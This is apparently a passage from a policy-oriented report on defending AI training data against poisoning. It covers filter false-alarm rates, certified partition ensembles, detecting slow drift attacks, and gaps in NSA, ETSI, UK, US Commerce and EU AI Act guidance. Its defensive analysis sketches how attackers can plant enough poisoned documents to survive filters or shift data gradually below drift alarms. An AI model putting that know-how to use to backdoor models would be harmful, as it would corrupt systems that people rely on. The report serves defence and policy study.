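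Suppose a filter is far better than any of those above. It catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean ones. A developer runs it on a billion clean documents that also have 250 poisoned ones among them:

- True alarms: 0.99 × 250 ≈ 248
- False alarms: 0.001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000,000

Only about one flagged document in 4,000 is actually poisoned, because clean documents outnumber poisoned ones by four million to one. A person who spent a minute on each flagged document would need almost 17,000 hours to read them all, or more than eight years of full-time work. That person would also have to recognise a poisoned document after reading thousands of harmless ones.

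The developer could instead delete everything the filter flags. This would remove only 0.1% of the clean text and leave two or three poisoned documents, probably too few for a backdoor. Deletion does more harm if the false alarms are mostly in a rare language or a specialised subject, which might lose most of its documents. It also destroys the evidence that someone attacked the dataset, unless the developer keeps the flagged documents elsewhere.

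An attacker could respond by planting more poisoned documents. Getting 250 past a filter that catches 99% would require planting about 25,000. Banerjee and Aarne make a similar calculation for a very large model trained on 100 trillion tokens. Even with a filter that catches 99.9%, an attacker would need only 287 million poisoned tokens, or 0.00029% of the text. That is still a thousand times as much as the attacker would need without the filter. Placing that much text in a particular developer's training data could be hard, and so much similar material might attract attention.

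A second filter helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, about 245 poisoned documents and 1,000 clean ones would be flagged by both filters, so about one in five of these documents would be poisoned. In practice, two filters tend to flag the same odd but harmless documents, so the improvement is smaller.

The problem is much milder for a small table. If five of the city's 10,000 rows are false, the same filter would produce about five true alarms and ten false ones. Someone could look up all 15 in an afternoon. The hard part is building a filter that catches 99% of false rows when each one looks plausible.

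### Agreement between sources

Another approach is to trust a record only if several sources agree on it. Suppose each of three sources independently has a 10% chance of carrying the same false figure. The chance that at least two carry it is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. But if one of the three copied another, those two always match, so the chance that a majority is wrong goes back up to 10%.

A developer comparing sources should count the organizations that collected the data independently, not the websites that publish it. Ten websites that copy the city's table provide no further evidence that it is correct. If they all copied an altered version, a developer who trusted the majority would reject the city's original figures. For a serious crash, the police, a hospital and an insurer that interviewed the driver might count as three independent sources.

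*TRIS* (2026) applies the idea to retrieval. Its software sits between a search tool and the AI model that writes the answer. The first stage groups the retrieved documents by meaning. If one group has a clear majority, the software drops every document outside it; otherwise it keeps them all. This could remove a lone false page, but also a lone correct one, such as the publisher's new correction when every other site still has the old figure. The software should therefore treat a signed correction from the publisher differently from an unsigned page that disagrees.

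### Ensembles and what they can guarantee

An *ensemble* is a group of models that vote on each answer. NSA and its partners recommend ensembles because poisoned data may affect only some of the models. This is true only if the models learned from different data. Ten weather models trained on ERA5 can all learn the same error and vote for it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models with overlapping training data share biases and cannot be fully independent, but in its experiments, dissimilar models still differed enough for voting to help.

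Training separate models on separate parts of the data makes it possible to prove a limit on the damage from corrupted records. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a hash of each record to assign it to one of many parts, trains a model on each part, and combines their predictions by vote. The assignment depends only on the record itself, so adding a record cannot move any other record to a different part.

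One added or removed record can therefore change only one model. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the winning answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up *n*₂, the result is safe against *r* additions or removals, where *r* is

(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − 1) / 2, rounded down.

Suppose 36 of 51 models classify junction 27 as dangerous and 15 classify it as safe. The formula gives (36 − 15 − 1) / 2 = 10. Ten changed votes would leave the result at 26 to 25, and an eleventh would reverse it. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, because it removes one record and adds another, possibly to a different part. An attacker could therefore alter any five records without changing the verdict on junction 27.

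The guarantee suits backdoors and targeted errors, where the number of false records often matters more than their share of the data. But it promises only that the ensemble would have given the same answer without the attack, and that answer may have been wrong anyway. The models are also less accurate, because each sees only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories:

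| Number of parts | Accuracy of a typical single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated for at least half of the test photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 23% | 45% | None |

Dividing the dataset into more parts allows a larger margin in theory, but here it left each model with so few photos that the votes were spread across many answers. On the simpler task of recognising handwritten digits, 1,200 models reached 96% accuracy and tolerated 448 changes.

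The method loses much less accuracy if the developer trusts the photos and doubts only their labels, because each model can then learn from all the photos while using only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts, this version was 89% accurate and tolerated 392 altered labels. It could suit a hospital that trusts its own scans but pays contractors to label them.

A developer can also assign records to parts by source instead of by row. If all of one officer's crash reports go to the same part, an officer who files 250 false reports still controls only one vote, and the formula counts corrupt officers instead of false rows. This requires reliable records of who submitted each report. In large districts, each part may also need reports from several officers so that every model has enough data.

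Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extend the method to language models. They divided 50,000 examples of AI agents using software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a small language model on each. In the median test case, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble of these models choose a particular wrong tool. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

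Running 500 models one after another on a single chip took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Running them all at once would restore the speed but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last few layers of each model made the ensemble about six times as fast but lowered its accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

Ensembles can also perform much better than their guarantees. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker manipulated 10% of the examples that teach a model which of two answers people prefer, far more than any guarantee covered. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against single models, but never more than 5.73% against ensembles of 20.

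The guarantee covers only the data the developer divided. All 500 models started from the same pretrained model, so they would all share any backdoor in it. Dividing the pretraining text as well would mean training hundreds of language models from scratch, each on a fraction of the usual text. Ghitu and Wicker also list triggered backdoors and attacks through prompts as problems their method does not solve by itself.

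### Sudden and gradual changes

Data also changes without anyone tampering with it, and a developer who retrains every month has to decide which changes to accept. The NSA and its partners offer a rule of thumb for telling an attack from *data drift*, the gradual change in the data a model receives after training. Slow changes are more likely to be drift, and abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack, because intruders often want large effects quickly. This is a reasonable first guess when a system that worked yesterday fails today, but it is much less reliable for a dataset.

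Sudden changes in data often have innocent causes. The Department for Transport's *Guide to severity adjustments for reported road casualties Great Britain* reports that about half of England's police forces switched to recording injuries by choosing them from a list, mostly within a few months in 2015 and 2016. Early analysis suggested that the new systems added 5–15% to the number of serious injuries recorded in Great Britain. The rise was steep in London and barely visible in Durham, where staff had already been checking severity carefully. A developer who applied the agencies' rule might have reported an attack on London's data. The agencies' examples of drift include a change of units from miles to kilometres, which would raise every recorded distance by 61% at once.

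The developer could check whether a switch explains the jump by comparing its date with the Department for Transport's list of when each force switched, but such lists contain mistakes too. The department gives June 2023 for the Welsh force Dyfed-Powys in its list and 2022 in its text, while the Welsh Government gives May 2023. The department warns that its dates are only indicative. A jump a month before the listed date is therefore weak evidence of tampering.

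A slow change in the data can be an attack. Suppose someone lowers one sensor's traffic counts by 2% a month, and the developer's software raises an alarm when the average changes by more than 10% from the month before. After three years, the counts have fallen to 48% of their true level (0.98³⁶) without setting off the alarm. Retraining makes this worse, because the model learns each month's false level as normal. The agencies recommend regular retraining on current data to correct for drift, so a developer who did only this, without other checks, would be helping the attacker.

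*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) concerns attackers who gradually shift what a detector classifies as normal traffic. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) adds that an attacker who knows the data well can imitate a genuine change in it. Such an attack can escape filters for unusual records, set off false drift alarms, and stop a model from adapting to real changes.

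The simplest defence against a slow attack is to compare each new file with both last month's file and a fixed old snapshot. In the traffic example, the same 10% alarm would sound in the sixth month, when the counts had fallen to 89% of their true level. A *cumulative sum* is more sensitive because it adds up small departures from the expected value, ignoring any below a set allowance for random variation, and raises an alarm when the total becomes large.

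An attacker who stays within the allowance will still escape detection. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) found a similar limit in experiments with simulated agents, where detectors missed gradual drift below a threshold. The researchers point out that tests with abrupt changes cannot reveal this limit, so developers should test their monitoring with slow changes too.

Comparing new data with a fixed snapshot will also flag genuine trends, such as drivers switching to a new bypass. The developer cannot tell from the speed of a change whether it is genuine, and needs to know whether the publisher has explained it and whether an independent source also recorded it. If traffic at one sensor has halved but the sensors on either side show no change, and no road has opened between them, the sensor or its data is probably wrong.

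When nobody can explain a change, the developer can keep using the old version of the affected part until someone does. The Department for Transport took a similar approach with Northamptonshire, whose police switched to a list of injuries in 2024. The department did not fully understand the new data's large effect on its statistical model, so it treated the force in that year's statistics as if it had not switched, and planned to investigate further in 2026.

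## What official guidance requires and what it omits

If the imaginary city were British, it could follow all of the UK government's advice on preparing data for AI and still publish its collision table without a hash or signature. Security agencies do recommend those protections, but they wrote mainly for a different audience, and almost all of their recommendations are voluntary.

### Who wrote the documents, and for whom

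The NSA and its partner agencies addressed their May 2025 guidance mainly to organisations that use AI in their daily work, including military suppliers, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Organisations face no penalty for ignoring the guidance.

The Department of Commerce and the UK government have both published advice on making data easier for AI to use. The Department wrote its January 2025 guidelines for its own staff, who publish more than 150,000 datasets, but also offers the guidelines to other publishers. It wants AI systems to answer accurately when a question calls for its data, and to prefer that data to less reliable sources. The UK government published its guidelines in January 2026 for data specialists and policymakers in the public sector.

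The UK also has a voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security, published in January 2025. According to Wired-Gov, the code was one of two foundations for a new European standard, and the government plans to update the code to match it. The standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), comes from ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body. National standards organisations had until September 30, 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Companies don't have to follow it unless a law or contract requires them to.

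NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is meant to give people who write rules and standards a common vocabulary. It distinguishes general damage, targeted errors, backdoors and *model poisoning*, in which an attacker tampers with the model itself. It surveys defences but does not require anyone to use them.

| Document | Main audience | Force |
|---|---|---|
| NSA and partners, May 2025 | Organisations that use AI | Advice |
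| Department of Commerce, January 2025 | The department's own publishers | Advice |
| UK government dataset guidelines, January 2026 | Public sector data staff and policymakers | Advice |
| UK code of practice, January 2025 | Developers, operators and data holders | Voluntary |
| ETSI standard, December 2025 | Developers, operators and data holders | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
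| NIST taxonomy | Researchers and writers of standards | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Binding, but not yet in application |

### The European law and its new dates

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the only rule in the table that both mentions data poisoning and carries fines. It requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on their training data. It does not specify the measures, so a company has to choose them itself or follow technical standards, which are late.

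The European Union amended the Act in July, partly because of that lateness. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Article 15 was due to apply on August 2, 2026 to systems that the Act lists by their use, such as those that select job applicants. The new date is December 2, 2027, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. For AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices, the date is August 2028.

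Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. A hospital or city could therefore use a model for several more years before Article 15 required anyone to protect it from poisoning.

The Act will never cover many of the systems that learn from open data. It does cover AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, which the July amendment defines as a system intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, not merely to assist users or improve efficiency. A model that sets speed limits at dangerous junctions would probably qualify, but a cycling app that uses the same collision table to suggest routes probably would not.

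Article 15 also places its duty on whoever puts the AI system on the market. It does not require the city to protect the published table, even if every model trained on the table is high-risk.

A separate part of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. A publisher might learn from the summary that a developer used its website, but not which version of a file the developer downloaded.

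### The gaps

| Protection | NSA and partners | Department of Commerce | UK government | ETSI | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Yes, in a signed log | Yes | Yes | Source and date of public training data | Origin of the data |
| Hashes for datasets | Yes | No | No | No, only for model components | Not specified |
| Signatures | Yes | Left to future work | No | No | Not specified |
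| Change logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Developer's audit trail | Not specified |
| Testing for poisoning | Yes, before each training run | General quality checks | General anomaly checks | General data checks, and monitoring after release | Required "where appropriate" |
| Supplier certification | Yes | No | No | Due diligence instead | Written agreements with some suppliers |
| Incident notice | No | Notice of changes left to future work | Staff roles only | To users of the AI system | To authorities, after serious incidents |

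The UK guidelines and their appendices do not mention poisoning, hashes or signatures. They call for access controls, encryption, audit logs and change logs, and their checklist includes whether "training datasets can be reconstructed exactly", which would help a developer recover from an attack. They also recommend recording how data moves between systems, but the stated purpose is to prevent *accidental* changes. The omission is understandable given the problems departments reported. The environment department still had more than 500 services that used paper forms, and the NHS had over 50 separate systems for managing contacts. People with those problems may not think first of an attacker, but they are also about to make their data much easier for AI systems to use.

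The Department of Commerce calls digital signatures "highly recommended", particularly for data that trains AI, because falsified data could bias a model or make it vulnerable. But this recommendation appears in a list of future work at the end of its guidance, with no deadline and nobody responsible for it. The same list includes a standard way to tell users that a dataset has changed, such as a web page or an email list.

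The department's automated checks look for missing values, inconsistent data types and formatting errors, and people then review unusual cases. The automated checks would not catch a false but plausible crash report. The department also prefers Croissant or a similar format for training data because it makes data easier to load. The format can also carry hashes, but that is not why the department prefers it.

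The department may have faced little outside pressure to do more. It received 37 responses to its public request for advice and held workshops with experts. Its appendix lists the technologies that respondents and experts repeatedly recommended, under headings such as file formats, compression, metadata and licences, and none is a tool for signing data. This is weak evidence about what users want, because the department had asked how to make its data ready for AI, not how to protect it.

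To prevent wrong figures, the department mainly advises that AI systems fetch each statistic from the official source instead of giving it from memory. This would limit the harm from poisoned copies that a model was trained on years ago. It would also make AI systems depend more on the department's live service, and the guidelines do not yet call for that service's replies to be digitally signed.

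ETSI requires developers to publish hashes for the model components they release, but has no matching rule for datasets. It requires them to document how they obtained public training data, because they will probably discover poisoning only after training, "if at all". It recommends recording at least the source and time of download, so that a developer can check whether a reported attack affected its data. These details identify the file only if the server gave every visitor the same one at that time. Recording a hash of the downloaded file would identify it even if the server gave visitors different files, and would take almost no extra work.

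### Nobody has to tell the publisher

The ETSI standard requires developers to tell the operators of an AI system about threats the developers cannot fix, and requires operators to tell the system's users. The EU Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths or major damage to infrastructure, to the authorities.

None of these documents requires a developer who finds a false record in a public dataset to tell the dataset's publisher. The developer can delete the record from its own copy while other developers train on the original. The Department of Commerce suggests a common feedback form for reporting problems, but lists this too as future work.

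ETSI's standard comes closest to giving data publishers a role. It defines a *data custodian* as anyone who controls permissions for data used in an AI system and the integrity of that data, and it notes that some of this data may come from public databases. By that definition, a city that publishes data could be a custodian for hundreds of AI systems it doesn't know about. The standard requires custodians to keep an inventory, manage versions and have tools to authenticate their data. But compliance is voluntary, and a city official publishing a spreadsheet has little reason to read a standard about securing AI models.

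### Where the advice conflicts or has dated

The Department of Commerce advises its staff to make their websites easy for automated programs to collect. NSA and its partners advise organisations not to use collections of crawled web pages unless they have the resources to check them, at least until infrastructure for establishing trust exists. If both audiences follow this advice, the department will prepare its pages for crawls that many cautious developers avoid. Signatures on the pages themselves could help, because a developer could then check a page without trusting whoever collected it.

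The department also suggests that each dataset's description include the date of the next update. This would help developers, but if the dataset accepts reports from strangers, an attacker could also use the date to decide when to submit false ones. Following the agencies' advice to freeze submissions and review them before each release would remove most of that risk.

In their security guidance, NSA and its partners suggest adding more clean training data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples if there are only a few of them. The 250-document study, published five months later, contradicts this advice for backdoors.

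### What a supplier's certificate could prove

NSA and its partners want buyers to consider requiring a certificate that any outside dataset or model is free of *known* corruption. They ask more of people who compile web datasets, who should be able to certify, as far as they can, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it. This certification also covers honest mistakes, so ECMWF could have certified ERA5 in good faith and been wrong about the data for Ethiopia.

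The value of a certificate depends on what exactly the supplier promises:

| The supplier certifies that | How a buyer could check |
|---|---|
| Nobody has changed the file since a stated date | Verify the signature |
| The supplier carried out a list of named checks | Inspect the records or repeat the checks |
| The supplier knows of no corruption | Find evidence of what its staff knew |
| The dataset contains no false records | Compare every record with independent evidence |

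A promise that a dataset contains no false records is almost impossible to support by sampling. To have a 99% chance of finding at least one of five false rows in the city's table, a supplier would have to check 60% of the rows, even if it recognised every false row it saw. For the same chance of finding at least one of 250 poisoned documents among a billion, it would have to check 1.8% of them, or 18 million documents.

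A promise about *known* corruption is easier to keep, and it has some value because it would discourage a supplier from selling a dataset that it had already withdrawn elsewhere. But it also gives suppliers a reason not to check their data thoroughly.

Certifying the checks avoids both problems. The agencies acknowledge that nobody can yet prescribe exact methods for filtering web data, and suggest that suppliers describe their methods and provide evidence, such as test results, that they work. ETSI requires developers to assess outside components and providers themselves, but does not ask for a certificate. Developers could use a signed list of checks and results in that assessment.

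These requirements are hard to apply to open data. The city offers its table under a licence that disclaims all warranties, and it has no reason to accept new risks for users who pay nothing. A developer that insists on a certificate must either do without the table or get a copy from a company that will certify it. Applied strictly, the rule could drive developers away from the most trustworthy source, since the certified copy has passed through one more organisation than the original.

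### Who would be liable for a false certificate

The agencies' guidance does not specify who pays if a certificate is false. In a private sale, that depends mostly on the contract. A buyer can make the certificate a warranty and claim damages if it is untrue, but has to show that the data was corrupted before delivery. Sellers also commonly cap their liability. If the cap is the dataset's price of $20,000 and retraining costs the buyer $3.5 million, the buyer can recover less than 1% of the loss.

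Public bodies are harder to sue. In 1980, fishermen died in a storm off New England that forecasters had failed to predict, and their families blamed a broken government weather buoy. A court awarded damages, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 1986, ruling that the law protects the government's discretion over how it runs such services.

A company that republishes official data may have less protection. After an airliner crashed in Alaska in 1973, a jury found against Jeppesen, the maker of the navigation chart. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 1985, even though the error came from the government procedure the chart depicted. Courts might not treat training data like a navigation chart, but the case suggests that a company that sells a certified copy of a government table could have to pay for the government's mistake.

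The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with companies that supply components, setting out what information and help the supplier will give. In July 2026, the EU added fines for breaking this rule. The Act does not clearly say whether a dataset is a component, and it exempts most free and open-source tools, so it is doubtful that the rule covers publishers of open data. The fines go to public authorities, not to anyone the system has harmed.

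People harmed by faulty software will be able to claim compensation under the EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after December 9, 2026. The rules do not treat information itself as a product, but they do cover digital services that a product depends on, and they list the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example. So the city would probably not be liable for an error in a monthly file, but a company that sells live traffic data to carmakers might be.

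### Would stricter checks reduce what governments publish?

The main objection to stricter checks is that publishers have little time and money, so each new step will delay some datasets and prevent the release of others. The UK guidelines contain some evidence for this. One government team needed more than a year to align privacy notices across departments before it could use AI to analyse public consultations. A consultancy warned that where senior managers have not said how much risk they will accept, the default answer can be "no". Staff who own datasets often lack the authority to enforce standards or obtain funding.

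Those delays came from legal and privacy questions, not from checks for tampering. But an official who must certify that a dataset contains nothing false has a new reason not to publish it. The CFPB similarly stopped publishing consumers' unverified accounts of their complaints.

Supporters of stricter checks reply that the basic ones are cheap. None of the guidance documents gives a cost per dataset, so the best available test is a rough estimate. Suppose the Department of Commerce released each of its 150,000 datasets once a year, and a full-time employee worked 1,800 hours:

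| Measure | Assumed staff time per dataset | Total hours a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic hashing and signing | 1 minute, to deal with failures | 2,500 | 1.4 |
| A written change note | 15 minutes | 37,500 | 21 |
| An independent review of the content | 16 hours | 2.4 million | 1,333 |

The times are guesses, and the department would also have to pay for secure equipment and for people who know how to manage keys. Even if every guess is wrong by a factor of three, reviewing everything would take hundreds of people, compared with a handful for signing everything. Computing time is a minor expense. At 500 megabytes a second, a computer could hash ECMWF's half-terabyte training edition of ERA5 in about 17 minutes.

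Delay is a strong objection to requiring an investigation of every dataset before release, but a weak one to requiring hashes, signatures and change notes. A review can delay a file by weeks, whereas signing it takes seconds. The difference is smaller for a parish council that publishes three spreadsheets a year, because it would have to set up a signing system for very little data. A national portal could sign the files for the council, but its signature would prove only what the portal had received.

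Private holders face the same costs, but have more freedom to decide against a measure. ETSI allows the operator of an AI system to consider the cost of a control and how much risk the company is willing to accept. A company could therefore follow the standard and still skip an independent review of its training data because it was too expensive. Outsiders might never learn of that decision, because the standard does not require the company to publish it.
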